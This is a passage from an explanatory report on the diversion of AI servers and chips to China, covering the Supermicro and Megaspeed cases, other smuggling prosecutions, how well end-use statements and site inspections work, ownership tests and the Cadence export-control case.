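That seems to have mattered in the part of the case that became public in December 2026. Prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, in a superseding indictment, which replaces the original charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers to China on behalf of "Megaspeed and its customers", among others. Megaspeed is a computing company in Singapore.

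Supermicro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not get through the company's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. (Megaspeed therefore appears to be a different company from Company-1, which was a very large customer.)

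The check on Megaspeed worked in the sense that Supermicro stopped dealing with it by name. But the demand for servers remained, as did a senior salesman who knew about it. The following July, prosecutors say, Liaw texted Shao to ask whether he could "quickly order 256 servers". The hold would have achieved more if Supermicro had treated it as a warning about the next large order from a company it knew little about, particularly one that came through the same people. It is hard to say how practical that would have been for a manufacturer during a boom, since many honest new customers were also placing large orders.

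The alleged Megaspeed order also shows how far an end user can be from the seller. Shao was behind the Japanese company, and Shao's own companies allegedly served as a front. Megaspeed was behind Shao, and its customers in China included a conglomerate with ties to the military. A careful seller who uncovered Megaspeed would have found the "real buyer" mentioned in Liaw's text message, but perhaps not the end user. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that diversion probably came from his company's "customer's customer's customer". The end user in this chain may have been even further removed. The charges do not accuse NVIDIA or Huang of direct involvement.

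#### How strong the evidence is

*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Chang and Shao are still at large. Megaspeed says it is conducting an internal inquiry and that its business is lawful.

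The plea and the camera footage leave little doubt that a scheme existed and that people staged fake servers. They are weaker evidence against Liaw. The case against him seems to rest heavily on messages prosecutors selected, and a jury has yet to hear his explanation of them. But if the text about the Japanese company is authentic and means what prosecutors say, it would be hard to explain innocently, because it names the customer his own company had blocked.

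Supermicro is not a defendant. It placed Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its contract with Sun and said the defendants had acted against its policies. In August 2026 it added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. It told CNN that it has a "robust compliance program". The August 2025 audit gives that claim some support, since a company indifferent to compliance would be unlikely to send auditors. But the audit came three months after the busiest period of alleged shipments, and Supermicro says it heard of the indictment from the US Attorney's Office. The March announcement credits the FBI and the Commerce Department with stopping the scheme but does not say what first drew their attention.

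### Smaller cases, and a different kind of seller

In a cruder case in Florida, prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, to buy NVIDIA chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Janford never took part in a property deal. The local U.S. Attorney, Gregory Kehoe, publicly asked why a real estate company would be sending AI chips to Southeast Asia, as FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported.

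Any supplier could have asked the same question, since Janford's name was on the order. But the alleged supplier was Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama and is one of the four defendants. If he was part of the conspiracy, the front company only had to look acceptable to anyone who examined the export papers, not to him. Raymond had been about to join Corvex, a computing company, which told Fortune (2025) that it had "no part" in the alleged activities and had withdrawn the job offer.

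The payments revealed more than the paperwork. The defendants allegedly received over $3.89 million by wire transfer from China. An honest supplier would see only Janford's payment. Janford's bank could see where the money had come from, but it would have had no particular reason to know that the purchases needed a licence.

In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The US Department of Justice says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors have charged two more people, Yuan and Gong, whose cases were still open when the department announced the pleas. The case involved relabelled goods, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists relabelling among the methods alleged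 across five US prosecutions. Relabelling is meant to deceive freight companies and customs officers, who seldom open a box to check its contents against the description, and it does not deceive the original seller.

In a newer case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, in October 2026 on suspicion of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Prosecutors say the servers travelled through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). The allegations are at an early stage, but if they are true, a single American computer company handled almost twice the value of goods in the Texas case.

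In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would end up with servers from Dell and Supermicro. Prosecutors later valued the transactions at about $390 million. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the suppliers had sold the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and that the authorities did not yet know whether Malaysia was the final destination. The police began investigating after an anonymous tip.

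| Case | Hardware | Company at the front | Alleged route | Legal stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Servers bought for about $2.5 billion | Company-1, in Southeast Asia | Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
| Janford, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported; ten HPE supercomputers with H100s and 50 H200 chips stopped | Janford Realtor | Malaysia and Thailand to China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
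| Hao Global, Texas | H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | Hao Global | From the United States, with China as the alleged market | Hsu and company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Earthmade, California | Servers worth over $300 million | Earthmade Computer | Malaysia and Singapore to China | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Singapore | Dell and Supermicro servers worth about $390 million | Companies in Singapore | Malaysia, then unknown | Three men charged with fraud in February 2025 |

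Adding these sums together would be misleading because some are purchases, some include shipments that never left, and the Singapore and Supermicro cases may overlap, since both involve Supermicro machines passing through Southeast Asia in 2024. Other prosecutions include one from March 2026, in which US authorities charged a man from Hong Kong and two Americans with conspiring to smuggle AI technology to China, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged With Conspiring to Smuggle AI*.

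The table also gives a biased picture of how smuggling works, because it includes only people who were caught. Janford's disguise was poor and its operation was small. Its 400 chips would fill 50 eight-chip servers, about one per cent of what Company-1 bought. A firm with a real data centre, real customers and some spare machines to sell would be much harder to detect, and nobody can tell from court records how many such firms there are.

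### What an end-use statement proves

A buyer often signs an end-use statement before the goods exist. The statement proves who gave what answer and when, but not that the answer was true. Even a truthful answer can become false, for instance if the buyer runs short of money six months later and sells the servers.

The Singapore case best illustrates what the document can do. Singapore is not obliged to enforce American export controls, so sending a restricted server to Malaysia or even China was not automatically a crime there, but lying to a supplier to obtain goods was. Dell and Supermicro had asked the buyers who would receive the servers, so Singapore's prosecutors could bring charges over false answers. Such charges are a valuable deterrent, but these came after the servers had gone.

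The end-user statement has been a poor filter. In the Supermicro case, it was allegedly used to get orders approved. A better test is to compare the statement with something that neither the buyer nor the salesperson wrote, such as the data centre's electricity contract or the bank record of who funded the purchase. Company-1 could sign a form declaring itself the end user of 5,000 servers at no cost, but to produce evidence of 50 megawatts of capacity, it would have had to build or rent that capacity, or involve a data-centre operator in the lie.

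Someone other than the sales team should make that comparison. If Liaw helped write the records, a compliance officer couldn't verify them by asking Liaw. Supermicro had a separate compliance team, which the defendants evidently thought they needed to deceive. It isn't publicly known whether that team contacted the supposed data centres itself or relied on information from the sales team.

### What a site visit proves

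An inspector who visits a customer can establish several different things, depending on how much trouble they take:

| What the inspector does | What it shows if all is well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counts boxes | Something of the right size and number is there | Empty boxes and replicas |
| Reads serial-number labels | The labels match the invoice | Labels moved from other machines |
| Switches machines on and reads the serial numbers stored in their chips | The real hardware is there that day | What happens tomorrow |
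| Examines months of power and network records | Someone has been using machines there | Who that someone is |

In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the preparations were aimed at an inspector who would look at the servers but not test them. The replicas did not work, so switching one on would have exposed them. This is hard to do when the servers are boxed in a warehouse, because an eight-chip server is heavy and draws around 10 kilowatts under load, more than an ordinary socket can supply. An inspector would have to bring suitable power or ask for a machine to be taken to a data centre, but the cost would have been small relative to the purchase.

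Inspectors also don't need to test every server. EconoTimes mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Starting all of them would take about 350 hours at ten minutes each. If one server in twenty were fake, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. If they were all fake, testing one would be enough. The inspector has to choose the sample, because a host who picks the machines can present only genuine ones.

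The storage should have raised questions. A company may own the boxed servers in its warehouse, but nobody is using them, so finding them there doesn't confirm who the end user is, even if every box is genuine. A delay can have an innocent reason, such as an unfinished data centre. But AI servers lose value quickly as new models appear, so a buyer who leaves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them in storage needs a good explanation.

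The findings of a successful inspection can also be out of date by the next day. If an inspector comes once a year, without warning, and tests every machine properly, a customer who sends the servers away the following morning has up to a year before the next visit. If the customer diverts them at a random point in the year, the diversion goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the servers may spend most of that time training models in China. Advance notice makes the problem worse, because a dishonest customer can borrow machines for the day. The staging that prosecutors describe took preparation, which suggests that the people doing it knew an inspection was coming.

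Inspections are more useful for protecting the next sale. By August 2025 the servers from the spring had allegedly been in China for about three months, and nothing the auditors found could have brought them back. If a supplier had inspected Company-1's first large delivery before releasing the second, its loss would have been limited to one delivery. Between late April and mid-May alone, $510 million worth of servers went out, so an audit every few months was far too slow. Holding back each delivery until someone has seen the last one running would delay an honest customer by some weeks. The manufacturer would also lose sales, since a customer in a hurry can go to a competitor that doesn't insist on inspections. That is a reason to expect few manufacturers to do it unless the law requires all of them to.

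## Ownership and control: the case of Megaspeed

A buyer owned by a Chinese company can need a licence even if it runs every server it orders in its own data centre. Ownership is the main question about Megaspeed, the Singapore computing company that Supermicro blocked in early 2025. NVIDIA looked into Megaspeed and found "no China shareholders". But a list of shareholders doesn't settle whether a sale needs a licence, which depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

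### Who can own or control a company

Merle Cloud, a hypothetical company in Singapore, rents out computing power and wants to buy a hundred servers. Its registered shareholders are Mr Ho, a Singaporean who holds 55% of the shares, and Halden Holdings, a Cayman Islands company that holds 45%. Neither is in China. A seller can buy an extract from Singapore's company register for a few dollars, but it will have more trouble learning who owns Halden, because the Cayman Islands does not publish shareholders' names. In this example, Redcliff Electronics, a Beijing company on the Entity List, owns 60% of Halden.

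The beneficial owner may be someone other than the registered shareholder. Suppose Mr Ho has privately agreed to hold his shares for Redcliff, vote as it tells him and pass on any dividends. The register would still be accurate, since it records who holds the shares, but in practice Merle would belong to Redcliff and whoever controls Redcliff. Redcliff would also be Merle's ultimate parent. Without the agreement, Mr Ho has the majority and Merle has no parent company.

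A company's headquarters are harder to identify than its shareholdings. Merle's registered address could be an office with two employees, while its chief executive and finance director work in Shanghai. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its officers direct and coordinate its activities, and warned lower courts not to accept a bare office or a mail drop. The case was about which courts can hear a lawsuit and does not bind BIS, but a seller could sensibly ask similar questions, such as where the executives live and who approves large contracts.

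Merle may also depend on a company that owns none of its shares. If Redcliff lent Merle 90% of the price of the servers, Redcliff could seize them if Merle defaulted, and the loan contract might let it veto new customers. Merle would then pass a test based on registered shareholders but fail one based on financial control, even if nobody had lied.

### What the US tests count

The headquarters test for AI chips applies to both the buyer and its ultimate parent, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia. After BIS's May 2026 guidance, sellers could no longer say they thought the requirement had lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule, but it was still just as hard for them to identify a buyer's parent.

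The Entity List, by contrast, restricts the organisations it names, and an unlisted subsidiary is legally a separate company. In September 2025 BIS adopted the 50% affiliates rule to close this gap. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations.

Redcliff owns 60% of Halden, so the rule treats Halden as if it were listed. It therefore counts Halden's whole 45% stake in Merle, though Redcliff's economic share of Merle is only 27% (60% of 45%). The rule doesn't cover Merle, because 45% is less than half. If Halden bought another 5% of Merle, the rule would cover it, though Redcliff's economic share would rise only to 30%. The rule would also cover Merle if a second listed company bought 5% of it.

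This rule is not in force. The United States suspended it for a year in November 2025, after a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The table runs Merle through each test, with and without Mr Ho's private agreement.

| Test | Going by the share register | If Mr Ho holds his shares for Redcliff |
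|---|---|---|
| Is Merle on the Entity List? | No | No |
| Does it have registered shareholders in China? | No | No |
| Would the 50% affiliates rule cover it? | No: listed owners hold 45% | Yes: Redcliff is behind all the shares |
| Is its ultimate parent in China? | No: Mr Ho has the majority | Yes, so Merle needs a licence for AI chips |
| Is its own headquarters in China? | Only if its managers really run it from Shanghai | The same |
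| Does a Chinese company finance it? | Yes, which is a reason to ask more | The same |

A loan does not by itself trigger a licence requirement, because the licensing rules deal with purchasers, consignees and end users, and a lender need not be any of these. But a lender who pays for a hundred servers usually expects something in return, and a seller who learns of the loan should ask what that is. If Redcliff will rent the computing power, the sale raises a separate legal question about renting chips to Chinese companies.

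Ownership matters less for new chip sales to Singapore than it did when Megaspeed was buying. At that time, a Singapore company with no Chinese parent could generally buy advanced AI chips without a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence for these chips to go to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but excludes certain recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Sellers in those countries now have to check ownership mainly to see whether a buyer qualifies for the exclusion.

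### Was Megaspeed a Chinese company?

Megaspeed separated from 7Road, a Chinese firm, in 2023. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025), summarising a New York Times investigation, describes 7Road as a government-owned cloud company. BIS has since identified "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, so there is little doubt about the connection.

Megaspeed's spin-off from 7Road may have ended its Chinese ownership or only disguised it. If 7Road kept control, then from 17 November 2023 anyone supplying Megaspeed with restricted chips needed a licence. If independent investors paid a fair price for the shares, 7Road was no longer the parent, and Megaspeed's Chinese past was not a legal obstacle. To tell which had happened, a supplier would need the sale contract, proof of who paid and any option for 7Road to buy the shares back. It is not publicly known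 whether NVIDIA saw such documents before concluding that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

In its September report, C4ADS (2026) cautiously describes a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. This is compatible with NVIDIA's finding, because a Singaporean shareholder can have Chinese business partners or hold shares for someone else. Many honest business people in Singapore have ties to China, and US law does not require a licence because of such ties alone.

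Where Megaspeed's managers worked is more relevant to the headquarters test. According to Cotton's letter, the company's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, and the few employees there said they rarely saw its executives, most of whom were based in China. Its chief executive, James Tan, was a Singaporean living in Shanghai. If executives in China made the important decisions, Megaspeed was arguably headquartered there, in which case its suppliers needed a licence regardless of who owned it.

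That argument has weak points. A data-centre company doesn't need many office workers, and an executive may live in Shanghai for family reasons. Cotton was also relaying press reports to request an investigation. No US authority has publicly concluded that Megaspeed's headquarters were in China, and BIS later listed the company under Singapore. But a supplier considering billions of dollars in sales should have wanted a clear answer about where the headquarters were, which a shareholder list could not provide.

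### Buying through Inspur's American subsidiary

Megaspeed bought much of its NVIDIA hardware through Aivres, the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Early reports put the purchases at $2 billion. That figure can be checked against Cotton's letter, which says that sales to Megaspeed were nearly 2% of a US company's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and 2% of that is $2.3 billion. C4ADS puts total imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion, in a passage that also credits Bloomberg and The New York Times.

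Inspur's place on the Entity List did not prevent this trade. The list restricts what suppliers may send to Inspur, but a sale from NVIDIA to Aivres inside the United States is not an export. The affiliates rule would not have changed that.

Aivres then sold the servers abroad, and as the exporter it had to check that Megaspeed was allowed to receive them. That included finding out whether Megaspeed was Chinese, although Aivres was itself a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company. This gave NVIDIA a reason to make its own checks on Megaspeed, which accounted for almost 2% of NVIDIA's largest business, though it does not prove that Aivres did its checks badly.

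### Imports, installed chips and money

Bloomberg reported a gap between the chips Megaspeed had imported and those installed in its data centres. If all $4.6 billion of imports had been eight-chip servers at $300,000 to $500,000 each, Megaspeed would have owned roughly 9,000 to 15,000 of them, which would take about 90 to 150 megawatts to run. The real figures would be lower if the imports included networking equipment, but the servers would still fill several large buildings.

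The missing chips could have been in storage, in data centres that reporters did not know about, or in China. Cotton's letter offers some evidence of storage, since it says that US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. As in the Supermicro case, boxed hardware is weak evidence of use. One data-centre landlord removed Megaspeed as a tenant. A landlord, unlike a distant supplier, can see when machines arrive, whether anyone switches them on and when they leave.

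The boldest published estimate comes from The Information, which reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to China over two years (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). That is about $3 billion more than the imports in the C4ADS report. Megaspeed cannot have shipped more than it received, so either much of the hardware arrived under other companies' names, the trade data missed it, or one of the totals is wrong. The first explanation is plausible because US prosecutors have alleged that one order went through a Japanese company. But an order for about a thousand servers would account for only $300 million to $500 million of the difference.

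Short sellers have also alleged, among other things, that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, financed Megaspeed. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they had a financial interest in alarming NVIDIA's shareholders. If the allegation were true, it would suggest who was going to use the chips, but a loan would not have made Alibaba Megaspeed's parent company.

Another claim about Alibaba, easily confused with this one, involves OBON, a company in Thailand, rather than Megaspeed. In a June letter to NVIDIA, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren mentioned reports that chips had reached Alibaba through OBON. She also cited an allegation by the short seller Culper Research that China still accounted for more than 20% of NVIDIA's computing revenue in fiscal 2026. That figure is not an estimate of diversion, because it includes both smuggled chips and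 business through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, some of which may have been legal.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that the company has hired outside lawyers to carry out an internal investigation. NVIDIA responded on ownership with its finding about the shareholders. On diversion in general, Warren's letter quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and cites a November 2025 Bloomberg video in which he again denied that chips were being diverted.

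By November, NVIDIA had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about five months. A company may reasonably stop supplying a customer on suspicion alone, so Huang's second denial does not necessarily contradict that decision. But investors who heard the denial had no way of knowing that NVIDIA had cut off one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia while the US government was investigating that customer.

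### The Commerce Department's inquiry

The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct or indirect sales to the company, and in June NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, agents from BIS and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive (no relation to NVIDIA's Jensen Huang). Justice later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

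The joint statement suggests that Megaspeed's purchases ended because NVIDIA stopped selling to it. This is a simpler explanation than the one Cotton gave in October 2025, that Megaspeed had stopped ordering once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling. NVIDIA acted the month after the government asked for its records, which suggests the request prompted the decision, though NVIDIA may already have been reviewing the account.

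The New York Times reported a less orderly handover on 9 November. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents in August 2025. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official who runs BIS, had given NVIDIA permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep working on the case and follow the rules strictly. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

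It is normal for a company's lawyer to talk to investigators who have asked the company for records. But the mention of the agents' own boss troubled officials, because it could make a request for a meeting feel like an instruction. A Commerce official has said nobody senior told the agents to share information with NVIDIA or interfere.

The Times account and the joint statement agree that Commerce investigated first and Justice then took over. The departments said that some press reports were inaccurate but did not specify which, and their statement did not mention the email. The order of events does not prove that Teter's message caused the transfer. Commerce cannot bring criminal charges itself, so Justice would have had to take the lead at some point if the evidence pointed to a crime. The emails and Justice's request for the pause could settle the question, but neither is public.

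The handover seems to have hindered Singapore's investigators. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which collects press reports and official documents, records that Singapore asked for American help in September 2025. Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance".

#### The delay in listing Megaspeed

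A criminal investigation does not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for so long. BIS can list a company because it poses a significant risk, without waiting for prosecutors to prove a crime. Prosecutors sometimes want a listing postponed to avoid warning suspects, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025, when federal agents came to its office.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department. In a television interview on 13 November, he said that the Treasury, the State Department, the War Department (formerly the Defense Department) and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months", "But Commerce has the pen." His remark may understate the other departments' power. An interagency committee decides on listings and can add a company by majority vote. Three of the bodies Bessent named can sit on that committee.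 Either nobody forced a vote, or running the process gave Commerce more influence than its single vote did.

Rogelberg also cites an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent months undoing efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable. Lutnick's motives remain uncertain because Bessent was his rival in the government and much of the rest of the account comes from unnamed officials. President Trump nearly conceded the delay, saying of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, alongside Jensen Huang.

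Supermicro had blocked Megaspeed in about February 2025 and NVIDIA followed in June, but each company kept its decision to itself. Because of the delay in listing Megaspeed, a distributor that checked its name against the US government's lists over the next 17 months would have found nothing. Prosecutors say that someone was still trying to buy servers for Megaspeed after Supermicro's hold. A public listing in the summer of 2025 would have alerted every supplier to the name, though it would not have stopped an order placed under a different one.

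#### What happened to NVIDIA's chief executive

Reports from November 2026 conflict because Jensen Huang left his job as Nvidia's CEO and returned to it within two weeks. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* (2026) reported that he resigned on 12 November after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025.

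On 23 November NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, president and director, effective immediately (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump had called for his reinstatement and said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Trump added that NVIDIA should continue its internal investigation of its export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Several congressional investigations are also continuing, and three House committees had arranged to interview Huang the following week (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

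The relationship matters for customer screening if it affected how NVIDIA treated Megaspeed, and no public evidence shows that it did. But a compliance department would find it difficult to turn down a large customer whose chief executive was close to the company's own. An investigation by the board or an outside firm would be more convincing than one by staff who report to Huang.

### The listing of November 2026

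Hours after NVIDIA announced Huang's return, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's stated reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had happened. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it.

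*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that investigations in the United States and Singapore are still open. The December indictment in the Supermicro case does not charge Megaspeed itself.

Sellers can now screen for these seven companies by name, without working out who the ultimate parent is. But BIS had to identify and name each one. While the affiliates rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically cover any other company, even one that Megaspeed wholly owns. If the suspension ends in January, the same restrictions will apply to any foreign company in which the seven hold at least half the shares. Sellers will still have to discover those holdings, and a new company whose shares are in an associate's name would look as independent on the register as Merle does.

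## What the seller knew: red flags, distributors and the duty to ask

Sending a restricted server straight to China without a licence is a violation whatever the seller believed. But if the server goes first to a distributor in a country where it needs no licence, the seller is usually liable only if the seller knew that a forbidden buyer was behind the order. The legal meaning of "knew" therefore largely determines how much a seller has to ask.

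### What counts as knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the US export rules, defines knowledge of a circumstance as being sure of it, substantially certain that it will occur, or aware of a "high probability" of it. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. "Reason to know" has the same definition in these rules, although it sounds like a weaker standard.

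The table applies this to Quillon Supply, the hypothetical Singapore distributor that orders a hundred servers.

| State of mind | What happens at the server maker | Is it knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Quillon tells a salesman by email that the servers are for a company run from Shenzhen | Yes |
| Awareness of a high probability | BIS warns the maker in writing that Quillon has sent earlier purchases on to China, and the maker ships without asking anything | Very probably |
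| Wilful blindness | The sales director suspects a Chinese buyer and tells staff not to ask Quillon who its customer is | Yes, if investigators can show the avoidance was deliberate |
| Carelessness | BIS puts Quillon on the Entity List. The maker closes its account, but a software fault lets one more order out | No, but shipping to a listed company without a licence is a violation anyway |

The Bureau of Industry and Security does send written warnings like the one in the second row. These "red flag" letters are about particular customers whose record of passing goods on makes a violation highly probable. A company that receives one should make further checks before filling the customer's next order.

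Carelessness and wilful blindness are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the seller failed to ask. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of "knowledge" and replacing the words "high probability". That standard could have made a seller liable for missing what a sensible exporter would have noticed. The text in force in August 2026 contains neither change, so an honest but inattentive seller still has a defence, at least on paper.

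Standing guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrows that defence by telling companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy would not protect a company, and would usually count against it when BIS set a penalty. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so companies need a way to get suspicious facts to a senior person who can judge them. Failing to set one up could itself be self-blinding. A seller that is still worried after making inquiries should drop the deal or give BIS everything it knows, normally in a licence application.

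The definition also has a gap for bulk sellers. Suppose one in twenty of a distributor's orders ends up in China, and the manufacturer knows this rate but can't tell which orders are diverted. A 5% chance is hardly a "high probability", so the manufacturer can argue each time that it lacks knowledge. Yet over a hundred independent orders, the chance that at least one is diverted is more than 99%, so the manufacturer can be almost certain that it is supplying forbidden buyers without "knowing" it of any single sale.

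### Red flags that nearly every AI buyer raises

In its May 2025 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 11 red flags specific to AI chips. The first is a customer that never received advanced AI chips before October 2022. The second is a customer that did, but has bought significantly more since then.

Almost every serious buyer of AI chips raises at least one of these two flags, so they are poor at identifying smugglers. A start-up founded in 2023 raises the first, and an established cloud company that expanded during the AI boom raises the second. The flags may still be useful, because a seller that took both literally would have to question nearly all its AI customers. But the guidance is only advice, and a seller could reasonably say that ordinary business growth explains the flag.

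Other items on the list are more selective. They include an end user whose address is a law firm or virtual office, a company whose English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language, and a recipient, such as a bank or mail centre, that would have no use for so many chips. The standing guidance adds two red flags aimed at replacement companies: a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed organisation, and a new customer asking for something designed for a former customer that BIS has since listed. A chip resembling Huawei's would fit the second, although the size of Sophgo's dies and orders was a plainer warning sign for TSMC.

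### Cadence and the university with another name

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List because of its supercomputers, which US officials linked to nuclear weapons work. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university, which used the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC), for another five years, through 56 sales and loans worth $45.3 million.

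Cadence's own files contained plenty of evidence linking CSCC to the university. Its customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist; 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Salespeople arranged training abroad for "CSCC" staff using invitation letters addressed to the university. Engineers supervised an installation at the university, and one technician described a site he visited as a "military based campus". In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the name CSCC in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

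Those employees had actual knowledge. Others in the company had clues but treated them as commercial problems. In 2016 the vice-president for the Asia-Pacific region, complaining about lost business, wrote to a senior colleague that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, one of the machines for which the university had been put on the Entity List. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and that a colleague could find nothing in Chinese either. The finance department's concern was whether CSCC would pay, and its payment history suggested that it would. Cadence China exported another $15.6 million of goods after that discussion.

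Cadence's export control officer told staff about the university's listing the same day. But the account was in another name, and the Justice Department says that employees in China hid the connection from the compliance staff. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, which meant relying on the word of the customer under suspicion. In September 2020 a change in the rules prompted the American legal team to investigate more closely, and it found the red flags and stopped the account. A similar review in 2015 would probably have found much the same, since some of the evidence already existed.

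Cadence then made a second mistake by agreeing to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". It transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021 and blocked the company the next month, shortly before BIS listed it.

The BIS order also covers apparent carelessness. Cadence had cut off three other customers, including Huawei, after BIS listed them, but gaps in its computer systems let them keep downloading software. Most of the downloads were useless without licence keys, which Cadence did not provide. BIS charged the downloads as violations too, without alleging that Cadence knew about them.

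In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls. The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and the civil penalty to $95.3 million. Because each agency gave credit for part of what Cadence paid the other, the total was just over $140 million, about three times the value of the sales. Cadence must also audit its export compliance twice and send BIS the results. The Justice Department counted Cadence's failure to come forward voluntarily against it.

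### How far down the chain

Cadence's staff visited their customer and ate with its representatives, but a chipmaker that sells through distributors may never meet the people who use its products. The US rules do not set how many steps down the supply chain it must check.

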